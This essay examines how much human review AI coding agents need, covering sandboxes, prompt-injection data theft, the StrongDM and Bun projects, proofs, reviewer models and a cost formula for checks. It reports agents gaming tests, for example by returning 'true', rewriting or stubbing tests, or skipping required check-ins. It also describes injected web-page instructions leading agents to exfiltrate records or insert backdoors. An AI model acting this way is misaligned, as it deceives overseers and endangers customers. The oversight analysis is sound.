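The sandbox makes this kind of error easier to look for. The programmer or the agent can run the billing program for a simulated year without charging anyone, and the drift shows up in the third month. But someone still has to think of running the program for a year, or of comparing the dates with the correct ones.

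The script could also pass every trial in the sandbox and then wipe out real customers' agreements, if none of the invented customers has agreed a special billing day with the sales staff. Copying real customer records into the sandbox would make the trials more realistic, but it would also give the agent valuable data that it could steal.

### Which access to remove

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that allow an attacker to steal data when one agent has all of them:

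- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

If the billing agent worked with real customer records, it could easily have all three capabilities. For the instruction injected into the web page about date formats to steal those records, the agent would have to read the page, read the records and send them out. Each step needs a different capability, so removing any one capability stops the theft.

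The programmer can therefore ask which of the three the task doesn't need. To fix a date error, the agent can do most of the work with invented customer records, so the programmer can remove the private data. Blocking outside connections should also be easy once the agent has the software it needs. Untrusted content is harder to remove completely, because even a customer's bug report counts as untrusted. By default, Codex's web search uses an OpenAI-maintained index rather than live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected instructions, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

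Agents for email are much harder to fix this way. An inbox is full of private data, and strangers can put text in it, so an email agent necessarily has the first two capabilities. The only one left to remove is sending, which is possible for an agent that sorts mail and writes drafts but not for one that answers customers.

Phoenix, in *The Lethal Trifecta*, calls any two of the three "survivable". That seems right for data theft, but the trifecta doesn't cover every kind of harm. An agent with no private data and no network connection could still read an injected instruction and add a hidden way into the billing program. The attacker doesn't need the agent to send anything, because the programmer will deploy the code.

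### Emails, payments and public posts

A sandbox keeps the effects of an agent's actions inside it, but an email to a customer is useful only if it leaves the sandbox. If the agent isn't allowed to send the email, the customer gets no answer. Once sent, the email is on a computer that neither the agent nor its user controls, and deleting the sent copy doesn't change what the customer has already read.

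Payments are similar. A refund is a second payment, and if the agent has paid a fraudster, getting the money back depends on the bank or the fraudster. Deleting a public post doesn't remove the copies other people have made. In all these cases, a second action can make up for some of the harm but doesn't undo the first.

People can still restrict such actions before allowing them:

- An agent may write drafts that a person sends.
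- It may email colleagues but not customers.
- It may spend up to $50 a day.

These limits are useful because they cap the total harm. An action within the limits can still be wrong, since an email to a colleague can contain a wrong figure and a $50 payment can go to the wrong person. Someone has to check these actions first or accept occasional mistakes.

Codex can ask for approval before an agent uses a connected app in a way that has side effects, even when the action is neither a shell command nor a file change. It always asks if the tool is labelled as destructive, but this protection depends on the tool's developer labelling it correctly.

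Some agents operate ordinary applications by moving the pointer and typing. When Claude does this through Claude Code, it works on the user's actual desktop rather than in an isolated environment, and the user gives permission for each application. Permission to use an email program therefore covers many actions at once.

### Every new tool needs configuring

Programmers object that sandboxes interfere with their work. A project may need a package site, a test database, a browser and several command-line tools, any of which may need access that the sandbox blocks. Haugland concedes that a naive sandbox would disrupt even basic builds and tests. In Cursor's early trials, agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access, until the developers changed the error messages to identify the limit that had blocked it.

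The billing agent would run into this immediately. Its tests need a database, and most database drivers (the software that programs use to communicate with a database) don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved site. Docker's command-line tool doesn't work there either. The usual workaround is to run the test command outside the sandbox, but the command then has the programmer's full access. If its configuration points to the live customer database, it can change that database. And if the test script is in the project folder, the agent can edit the script before running it. Anthropic recommends that the user review such a script each time before it runs, so the user again gets a permission prompt for each run.

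Organisations have trouble with settings too. On Cursor's user forum, a company representative said in 2026 that when an administrator enters a list of approved sites, it replaces the default list instead of adding to it. In the same discussion, a user complained that the new sandbox was blocking work on a remote server. People who get stuck like this may switch the sandbox off. Even if nobody switches it off, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox by default when the sandbox can't start, though an administrator can change that setting.

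Much of this work needs doing only once. After someone approves a package site, the agent can download from it a thousand times. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes reusable profiles that let an agent write to the project, hide files containing passwords and connect only to named sites. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar shared policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

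In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent lists the sites a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If the second model approves, only that command can reach those sites, and only while it runs. This reduces configuration, but it brings back the command-by-command judgement that the fixed limits were supposed to replace.

For the billing tests, a virtual machine would be better than an exception. The programmer can put the test database in the same virtual machine as the agent, so the tests can reach it but have no route to the live database. Setting this up might take an afternoon, which is a lot of time for one date error but not for a program that agents will work on every week.

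## The case for tests, proofs and reviewing models

A programmer who takes the third view would accept the billing fix without reading the 600 lines if other evidence showed the invoices would be right. That evidence might be a test that runs the program for a simulated year, a mathematical proof about the dates, or a review by another model. The programmer could still keep the agent in a sandbox.

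### Trusting an agent like another team

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) wrote in May that he had stopped reviewing every line of his agents' code, even for production software. His example was a routine request for a web address where other programs can fetch the results of a database query. He expects Claude Code to get that right, including the tests and documentation, so he doesn't read the code. He also felt guilty about this and wondered whether using unreviewed code in production was responsible.

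It helped him to remember his time as a manager at larger companies, where his team relied on software from other teams. If another team gave him a service for resizing images, he would read the documentation and start using it. He would look at the code only if the service seemed to have bugs or ran slowly. He now treats agents in much the same way.

Willison sees a weakness in the comparison. Unlike the other team, Claude Code has no professional reputation to protect and can't answer for its work. An established image service also has users who would have noticed if it cropped everyone's photos, while the agent's code may be ten minutes old. Willison makes a similar point about software from strangers. An agent can produce a project with a hundred commits, a beautiful introduction and thorough tests in half an hour, so he now gives more weight to whether somebody has used the software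 every day for two weeks.

He also worries about the normalisation of deviance, which is when people come to accept a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong so far. Each time an agent gets something right without supervision, he is more likely to trust it later at the wrong moment. An agent that gets one routine change in a hundred wrong will still get 50 in a row right about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). So a programmer who relaxes after 50 good changes has learned that the agent isn't terrible, but can't tell whether its error rate is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

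### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, a company that makes software for controlling who can access which systems, went much further than Willison. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes how a team of three, which he founded with two colleagues in July 2025, works under two rules: people must not write code, and people must not review it. The process goes roughly like this:

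1. People write a specification and choose scenarios. A scenario is a story of how someone would use the software to get something done, from start to finish.
2. Agents write the code.
3. Simulated users go through the scenarios, using copies of the outside services that the software connects to.
4. A model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied a real user. The share of runs that would is the satisfaction score.
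5. The agents revise the code and the process repeats, with no human review of the code.

The team added the scenarios because agents took shortcuts to pass ordinary tests, such as writing a function that always returned "true". If the function is supposed to decide whether someone may open a document, that shortcut passes any test that only tries people with permission. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code, so StrongDM often stores its scenarios outside the code base. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective.

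StrongDM uses a score instead of pass or fail because much of its software contains agents, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. If 970 of 1,000 runs would satisfy the user, the score is 97%. Somebody still has to look at the other 30, because the score is the same whether they are clumsy messages or cases in which a customer opened someone else's invoice.

StrongDM's copies of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and three other outside services let it run thousands of scenarios an hour and try failures that would be dangerous on the real services. According to Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, agents built the copies from the services' public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created them, also required each copy to work with the popular libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. That is a good check because the libraries come from outside StrongDM,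 but it won't reveal a quirk of the real Slack that neither the documentation nor the libraries reflect.

McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price. McCarthy gives no figures for defects before or after release. His account is good evidence that three people can produce working demonstrations this way, but much weaker evidence that the software is reliable enough for its purpose.

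### When agents write the tests too

An agent that writes both the code and the tests can repeat a misunderstanding in both, so Wang and colleagues don't count such tests as independent evidence. For example, an agent that wrongly moves the billing day to the 28th permanently may also write a test that expects an invoice on 28 March, and the faulty program will pass.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects to StrongDM's use of similar models to write code and judge it. The article argues that testing someone else's code is useful because the two people bring different assumptions, and that this difference shrinks when similar models do both jobs. It adds that an agent working towards a satisfaction score may learn to get high scores without doing what users need. Always returning "true" was a crude case, and the article predicts that subtler ones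 will be harder to catch.

Hiding the scenarios from the agents makes this kind of cheating harder, but it doesn't help if the judging model has the same misunderstanding as the model that wrote the code. The article's claim that no human wrote the tests is probably too strong, because people at StrongDM choose and shape the scenarios. A scenario in which a customer who joined on 31 January checks a year of invoices would expose the billing error, and its author wouldn't need to read any code.

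The objection is weaker if the tests existed before the agents started work, as they did in one of the largest coding projects agents have completed.

### The Bun port

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Forgetting to release memory, or releasing it twice, had caused a long series of leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes, so in May 2026 Sumner had agents translate the whole program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published that July, describes the work. Sumner had an interest in the translation looking good, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

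The port took 11 days and added 1,009,272 lines. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, one person would need more than 2,500 hours to read the new code once.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. He tried it on three files before using it on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers could see the changes but not the author's reasoning. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests.

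Some agents took shortcuts here too. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions with errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing models to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In general, he changed the instructions that produced bad code instead of correcting the code by hand.

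Bun's existing test suite made the Rust rewrite much easier to trust. The tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and check what Bun does from the outside, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests. For cases without a test, the agents could use the old program as the standard, because the new code was supposed to do whatever the old code did. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an "extremely robust test suite" among the conditions for repeating the project, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

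Most requests to an agent don't come with such a standard. The billing program's old tests could show that customers who joined on the 5th still get their invoices on the 5th, but not what should happen to customers who joined on the 31st, because the old behaviour for those customers was the bug.

Sumner didn't rely on tests alone for the port, either. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running and that the reviewing models were catching differences between the two versions, and he read a lot of the code side by side.

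Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported critics' claims that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. Some edits may have been legitimate. One test passed only if Bun gave an error on a very deeply nested file, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory and could read the file.

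### Defects found since the port

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, the Zig code put a necessary step inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that step in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent removes the whole line from the version that users get. As a result, part of Bun's development server broke in that version, though it still worked in the one that programmers use for debugging. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place of the right one, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects were large enough to reach the lower limit.

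Two reviewing models had examined every line, and the tests had passed on all platforms, before anyone found these faults. Nineteen faults in a million lines is still a small number, about one per 53,000. But it only includes the faults people had noticed by July, when Bun had not yet published a stable release of the Rust version.

Claude Code had already been running on the port since 17 June, and Willison found evidence of this in the copy on his computer. The stable release, version 1.4, followed on 20 August. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues and describe at least 13 bugs as regressions, meaning that 1.4.0 broke something that had worked before. For example, some web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a common command for deleting folders failed.

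It is unclear how many of these came from the port, because version 1.4 also contained a rewritten HTTP implementation and a long list of new features (Bun, 2026). In October, Sumner (2026) announced another 166 fixes in *Bun v1.4.3*, but the number of fixes doesn't measure the port's quality when releases also repair old bugs and add features.

By Sumner's count, the Rust port also fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. Prisma, which runs the port in production, found that it behaved better than the old version under the company's own conditions. Prisma also said that the translated code still needed review, and that the parts not yet in the usual Rust style needed reworking in pieces small enough for a person to understand.

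Just before the August release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeated delays and the amount of "unsafe" code. In Rust, a block marked as unsafe can do things that the compiler doesn't check for safety. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI produced in May, counted 13,365 such blocks. Sumner estimated that unsafe blocks contained about 4% of the Rust code in July. Many are single lines that call software in another language, but Piirainen has a point, since the compiler's protection was the main reason for the port and doesn't fully apply in these blocks.

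### What a proof settles

Rust's compiler rules out certain memory errors in every possible run of code outside unsafe blocks. A test can't do that because it covers only the cases someone tried. A machine-checked proof offers the same kind of guarantee for other properties, such as whether an invoice date is right.

Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A proof in Lean starts with a precise statement of the theorem, followed by a series of steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. An agent could produce 10,000 lines that no person understands, and if the kernel accepts them and they rest on no unproved assumptions, the theorem is true as stated.

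Formal proof is the strongest case for not reading an agent's work. But somebody has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether the statement matches what they meant.

Suppose the programmer asks for a proof that every customer gets exactly one invoice in every calendar month. The faulty billing program satisfies this, because a customer whose invoices drift from the 31st to the 28th still gets one a month. The agent could deliver a valid proof and the dates would still be wrong. The programmer needed a proof that each invoice goes out on the customer's sign-up day, or on the last day of the month if the month is too short. No valid proof of this exists for the faulty program. A proof for the corrected program would cover every customer and every leap year.

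Even the better statement leaves out customers who agreed a different billing day with the sales staff, and it doesn't cover who can open whose invoices. The proof also has to apply to the program the company actually runs, and it normally assumes that the database and the computer's clock work properly. Still, checking one sentence about dates is much easier than checking 600 lines of code, and people who have never programmed can help.

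Mathematics suits this method better than billing, because a theorem doesn't depend on a database or on what a salesperson promised. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, The Next Web reported that month. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A mathematician has to follow the argument step by step if a manuscript has no formal proof, but if it has a Lean proof, they can instead check whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The two may differ. For example, if a definition accidentally describes objects that don't exist, any statement about all of them is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or interesting.

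Programmers already trust a lot of code they don't read. Ferris and Bonilla point out that when FORTRAN began translating programs into machine code in the 1950s, checking each machine instruction by hand became less practical. Over the following decades, computer scientists developed other ways to check compilers, including proofs, standard test programs and random tests that compare different compilers' results. Ferris and Bonilla also say the comparison is limited, because a compiler gets an exact program to translate, while an agent often has to guess what an incomplete request means and may change its own tests. The Bun port was closer to a compiler's job than most tasks people give agents.

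### Models that review code

Few companies have a million existing checks or a formal specification, so many have a second model review the finished changes.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a code review system that the internet infrastructure company built for its own engineers, who often waited hours for a colleague's first comments. The company first tried several existing review tools, which worked fairly well but weren't flexible enough for a company its size. It then gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The model produced many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that weren't there, and recommended adding error handling to functions that already had it.

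In the later system, up to seven reviewing models examine each change an engineer proposes. Each model has its own instructions, and together they cover areas such as security, performance, code quality, documentation and Cloudflare's internal engineering rules. Each can open other files and search the code base, which helps it find problems that aren't visible in the changed lines. A coordinator model then removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. The system can approve a change or block it.

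Cloudflare has run its reviewing models on tens of thousands of proposed changes and calls their accuracy impressive, but it is judging its own system. A useful measurement would compare the faults the models caught with the faults found later in changes they had approved.

A reviewing model can find real faults even when the same model wrote the code. In the Bun port, one reviewer caught new code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that another part of the program was still going to use. Sumner thinks that a model, like a person, tends to be biased toward getting its own code accepted, so he withheld the author's reasoning from the reviewers to keep them from simply following it. But the reviewer still has the same training as the author. If that training didn't cover some difference between Zig and Rust, a mistake the author makes because of it will probably get past the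 reviewer too.

In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the programmer Julien Danjou writes that he hasn't read a full set of changes line by line in weeks. He uses many reviewing models, though he accepts that they share a base model and therefore share blind spots. He argues that an author has to get everything right, while a reviewer only has to point out one thing that deserves a second look, so looking from many angles improves the odds of catching a problem. He admits that he can't cleanly prove that the reviewers catch more than he would alone.

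How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss different things. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty, and a reviewing model catches 80% of the faults it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 2% of changes are still faulty after the review. Now suppose that half the faults are invisible to both models. The reviewer catches 80% of the visible half, which leaves 1% of changes with a visible fault and 5% with an invisible one, 6% in total. More reviewers of the same kind barely help:

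| Number of reviewing models | Faulty changes left if the reviewers miss faults independently | Faulty changes left if half the faults are invisible to all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

If a share *f* of changes is faulty, no model can detect a share *b* of those faults, and each of *n* reviewers independently catches a share *c* of the rest, the share of changes still faulty after review is *f* × [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ]. Adding reviewers shrinks (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ but does not change *b*.

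The numbers are made up, and the 50% is not an estimate of how many faults are invisible, but they show how a company could overestimate its reviewer. If it tested the reviewer on bugs invented by the same model, it might measure a catch rate of 80% when the rate on faults in its real code would be 40%, because the invented bugs would all be of a kind that the model can recognise.

To reduce the invisible share, a company needs a check that fails in different ways. It could use a model from another developer, although different models may have learned some of the same mistakes. Danjou relies on automated checks that he wrote and read himself, followed by a final review of whether the change fits what people at his company know but never wrote down. In the billing example, that unwritten knowledge would include the promises the sales staff had made.

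### Checks that gave the wrong answer

In Ferris and Bonilla's case study, the woman who used agents to build a healthcare platform couldn't check the code by reading it, so the study is a good test of how much the other evidence can show.

Some of her checks worked well. She tried every change in a private copy of the platform before releasing it, which was a good way to judge anything she could see, such as a scheduling page. She also tested her tests by deliberately recreating a failure and confirming that the test for it failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. For the billing fix, this would mean putting the faulty date formula back and running the tests again. The agent's February test would still pass, which would show that it can't detect the drift.

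Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four published sets of security standards and rules that she hadn't consulted when she built the checks. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or about 82%. That is impressive for someone without software training, but it shows only that a check existed for each of those 69 items, not that the checks worked or that the platform was secure.

Her checks failed mostly where she couldn't see the result herself, as with the backup monitors and the silent audit described earlier. Each check showed less than it seemed to. A billing company could easily make the same mistake by counting the invoices it sends each month. The count would stay correct throughout the drift, because every customer would still get an invoice.

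The worst incident began when a monitor wrongly flagged a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. If the monitor had been limited to sending her messages, she would have lost a few minutes to the false alarm.

A separate agent, with no access to the original conversation, reviewed each change before it reached the private copy. The reviewer and the builder both used Claude models, so they may have missed the same errors. For difficult decisions, she could also ask models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question, and each answered without seeing the others' replies.

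Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform, and they can't say whether her methods led to fewer defects than other methods would have. She didn't rely on those methods alone. The agents had no access to production data, and no change went live until she approved it.

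## The case for checking according to the stakes

A programmer who takes the fourth view would want the billing agent to stop before it runs its database script on live records, but not before it lists the files in a folder. Reading a reworded invoice label takes time away from checking the script, so people who check selectively try to spend their time where it prevents the most harm.

### When a check pays for itself

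Whether a check is worth doing depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that an action or result contains a serious error
- *L*, the loss if that error takes effect
- *d*, the chance that the check catches the error in time
- *c*, the cost of the check, which is mostly somebody's time

With no check, the expected loss (the average over many similar cases) is *p* × *L*. With a check, an error still gets through with probability 1 − *d*, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but somebody has spent *c*. The loss has fallen by *p* × *d* × *L*, so the check pays when

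*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

It is easy to forget *d*. A sales manager who can't read code adds almost nothing by approving the database script, even though a lot is at stake, because they would approve a faulty one too.

Both *p* and *d* refer to the errors that remain when the check starts. If tests have already removed most of the errors, *p* is lower for the next reviewer. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which lowers *d*. If a check often stops harmless work, *c* should include the time people lose as a result.

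Harm during the run and harm after release come from different errors, so each kind of harm needs its own *p*:

expected loss = *p*(run) × *L*(run) + *p*(release) × *L*(release)

A sandbox lowers the chance of harm during the agent's run but not after its code is released. Reviewing the finished code lowers only the chance of harm after release.

### The billing fix in numbers

The figures below are illustrative, with a programmer's time at $60 an hour. Only the 0.136 was measured. It is the share of dangerous commands that people caught in an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which a later section examines.

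| What the programmer checks | *p* | *d* | *L* | Benefit (*p* × *d* × *L*) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One command that can reach the live database | 0.001 | 0.136 | $20,000 | $2.72 | $0.17 (10 seconds) |
| The same command in a sandbox | 0.001 | 0.136 | $20 | $0.003 | $0.17 (10 seconds) |
| The finished change | 0.05 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $50 | $30 (half an hour) |
| The same change in a throwaway prototype | 0.05 | 0.5 | $20 | $0.50 | $30 (half an hour) |

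Outside the sandbox, spending ten seconds checking a command is worth about 16 times what it costs. Inside it, the benefit is well under a cent, so the programmer may as well stop approving commands. The programmer has the same reason to review the finished change with or without a sandbox.

The first row makes permission prompts look better than they are. Over 200 commands, the expected loss with no checks is 200 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $4,000. Approving every command saves $544 of that for about $33 of the programmer's time. That is a good return, but it leaves $3,456 of expected loss. A sandbox cuts the expected loss to $4. Assuming its boundary holds, it is much better value even if it takes an afternoon to set up, at a cost of $240. The formula only compares a check with doing nothing, so the programmer still has to compare that check with the alternatives.

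At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, the programmer can read about 200 lines in half an hour, such as the ones that calculate dates. Reading the other 400 lines would take another hour and cost $60. If this raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.7, the extra hour is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $20, and the programmer should stop after the first 200 lines. If a billing error could cost $20,000, the extra hour is worth $200 and the programmer should read everything. When the possible loss is above $6,000, the extra hour is worth more than it costs, so someone who follows the formula reads every line, just like someone who holds the first view.

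Nobody knows *p* exactly, but sometimes this doesn't matter. Even if the prototype were certain to contain a serious error, half an hour's review would be worth only $10. In the sandbox, about one command in 16 would have to be dangerous before ten seconds of attention was worthwhile. The estimate matters more for the finished change, because review is worthwhile at an error rate of 5% but not at 2%, and a programmer could easily mistake one for the other.

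### Trivial prompts make serious ones less useful

A prompt that takes only ten seconds to answer still uses up attention. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose the billing agent's 51st prompt is a request to run its script on the live database, with a 5% chance of doing $20,000 of damage. If the programmer is as alert as the testers were early on, the prompt is worth 0.05 × 0.17 × $20,000 = $170. After 50 requests to list files and run tests, its value falls to $50. If those 50 requests caused the whole decline, each one cost $2.40 in lost protection, about 14 times the value of the ten seconds spent on it. The true cost is probably lower, since people also get tired or bored for other reasons.

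So there is a reason to drop trivial checks even when they take almost no effort and would very occasionally catch something. People may also think harder about questions that come up rarely and are more substantial. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Part of that gap must come from the questions themselves, since a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests.

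### How developers decide

Developers don't seem to calculate any of this, but many check some work much more closely than other work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned the work with them, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly.

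How closely the developers reviewed a result depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Another reviewed an agent's additions to existing code more strictly than a person's. A third was content with "letting the agent just run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

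The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed. They judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, accepted passing tests as proof the code was right, or skimmed the list of changes. These shortcuts save time but catch fewer errors, which can be reasonable when little is at stake.

Some developers also trusted the agent more on unfamiliar work because they couldn't judge its output, which is harder to defend. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". That review satisfied the strict rule of reading everything, but *d* was probably very low. A half-hour review by a colleague who knew Go would have been a better check.

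Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most of their participants were at well-resourced companies, where the cost of using models hardly affected how they checked the work.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. Nine of the 13 were working in their area of expertise, and all of them carefully reviewed every change. Another wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing system. The other three were working on something unfamiliar and didn't necessarily read the code. They monitored the agent's decisions, rejected software packages it proposed to install, and tried out the program. Trying out the program makes sense for someone who can't judge the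 code, because it will probably catch more than reading would.

The survey asked which tasks people preferred to do with agents and which without. The researchers then counted how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable:

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Boilerplate (standard code that every project needs) | 25 | 0 |
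| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| Business logic, or work that needs specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Deployment and its infrastructure | 3 | 8 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

The billing fix is business logic, even though it looks like a small task. People who commented on using an agent's code without changing or verifying it opposed doing so by 23 to 5. Nobody in the survey thought agents were suitable for fully autonomous work, even though Huang and colleagues recruited people active in AI projects on GitHub, who probably like agents more than most programmers do. Both this study and the interviews date from 2025, so developers may well hand over more to the stronger models of 2026.

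### An agent that learns when to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 developers, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven wanted the agent to check in with them at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get past review. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code.

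The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to ask the developer for approval. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how far its effects could spread, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. Depending on the score, the agent goes ahead silently, goes ahead and adds a line to its summary, or stops to ask. Five approvals for edits to one file make the agent less likely to ask about that file, and three denials make it more likely.

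Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 changes in total, using invented histories of approvals and denials in place of real developers. For a cautious developer, a separate model judged that four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others, while Claude Code, which had the same preferences in a file of written instructions, stopped for only two of the four. For a permissive developer, no check-ins were needed. Hedwig made four and Claude Code made none. The test is far too small to show which agent is better, but it shows that an agent can skip a check its written instructions call for.

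It is also risky to treat every approval as a sign of trust. In this test, a developer who approved at least 90% of requests counted as wanting fewer check-ins. Anthropic says that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably without reading. An agent that learned from those approvals would stop asking the people who pay the least attention, because they approve requests without reading them.

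### Five things to look at

A programmer can't look up *p* or *L* for a particular change, but can usually answer some simpler questions about it. The developers' accounts suggest five:

| Question | What it affects | A light check may do | A close check is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can someone undo it? | *L* | Editing a file that Git tracks | Emailing invoices |
| Who is affected? | *L* | A page that only the programmer uses | Every customer |
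| Does it involve secrets or live systems? | *L* | A test database | The password to the live database |
| Is it new? | *p* and *d* | A report like ten existing ones | A new way of calculating dates |
| Is it easy to test? | *d* and *c* | The date formula | Promises made by the sales staff |

The answers have to be combined because the quantities multiply. If someone can undo an action completely and at once, *L* is close to zero and it hardly matters how new the action is. Leaking a secret can't be undone this way. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it can't get back the customer records that the thief has already copied.

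If the work is easy to test, the programmer should test it and then read less of it. A simulated year of invoices takes seconds to run, and reading the date formula afterwards adds little. The best way to check for customers' private agreements about billing days is probably to ask the sales staff.

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how closely a change needs checking. Removing the check on who is making a request might take only three lines, while a thousand lines of invented test data could be nearly harmless.

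### When somebody misjudges the stakes

People sometimes have to read a change to find out how much is at stake. Suppose the programmer reads the date calculation in the billing fix but skips a file that the agent describes as tidied up. If the agent removed the access check in that file, the programmer has skipped the most dangerous part of the change because the description sounded routine.

Companies can reduce this risk by choosing what to review based on facts other than the agent's own description of its work. They could require a person to review any change to the files that handle logins, payments or permissions, however the agent summarises it. They can also check a random sample of the work that nobody would otherwise read. If a company samples 40 "low-risk" changes and finds serious errors in four, the error rate is probably closer to 10% than to the 1% it may have assumed.

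Losses can also add up. An error that costs $20 isn't worth half an hour of anyone's time, but if an agent makes the same one for a thousand customers, the company loses $20,000. And a prototype can turn into a product without anybody deciding that it should. In the example above, reviewing the program was worth 50 cents when it was a throwaway but is worth $50 once customers depend on it, so somebody should review it then.

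Expected losses are also a bad guide to disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $10,000. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million should be willing to spend more than $10,000 to avoid that risk, or should keep the agent away from anything that could cause such a loss.

Finally, the formula includes only the value of catching errors, but reading code also helps people understand it, as the advocates of reading every line point out. If having a second person who knows how the billing code works is worth $40 to the company, a half-hour review pays for itself even when the code is fine. A team that drops every review with a low *p* × *d* × *L* could slowly lose the knowledge it needs to do the important reviews well.

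### Singapore's guidance on checkpoints

Some official guidance takes the same approach. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It defines risk in terms of how likely something is to go wrong and how severe the consequences would be, and asks organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action. It suggests checkpoints for:

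- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the agent's job
- anything the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

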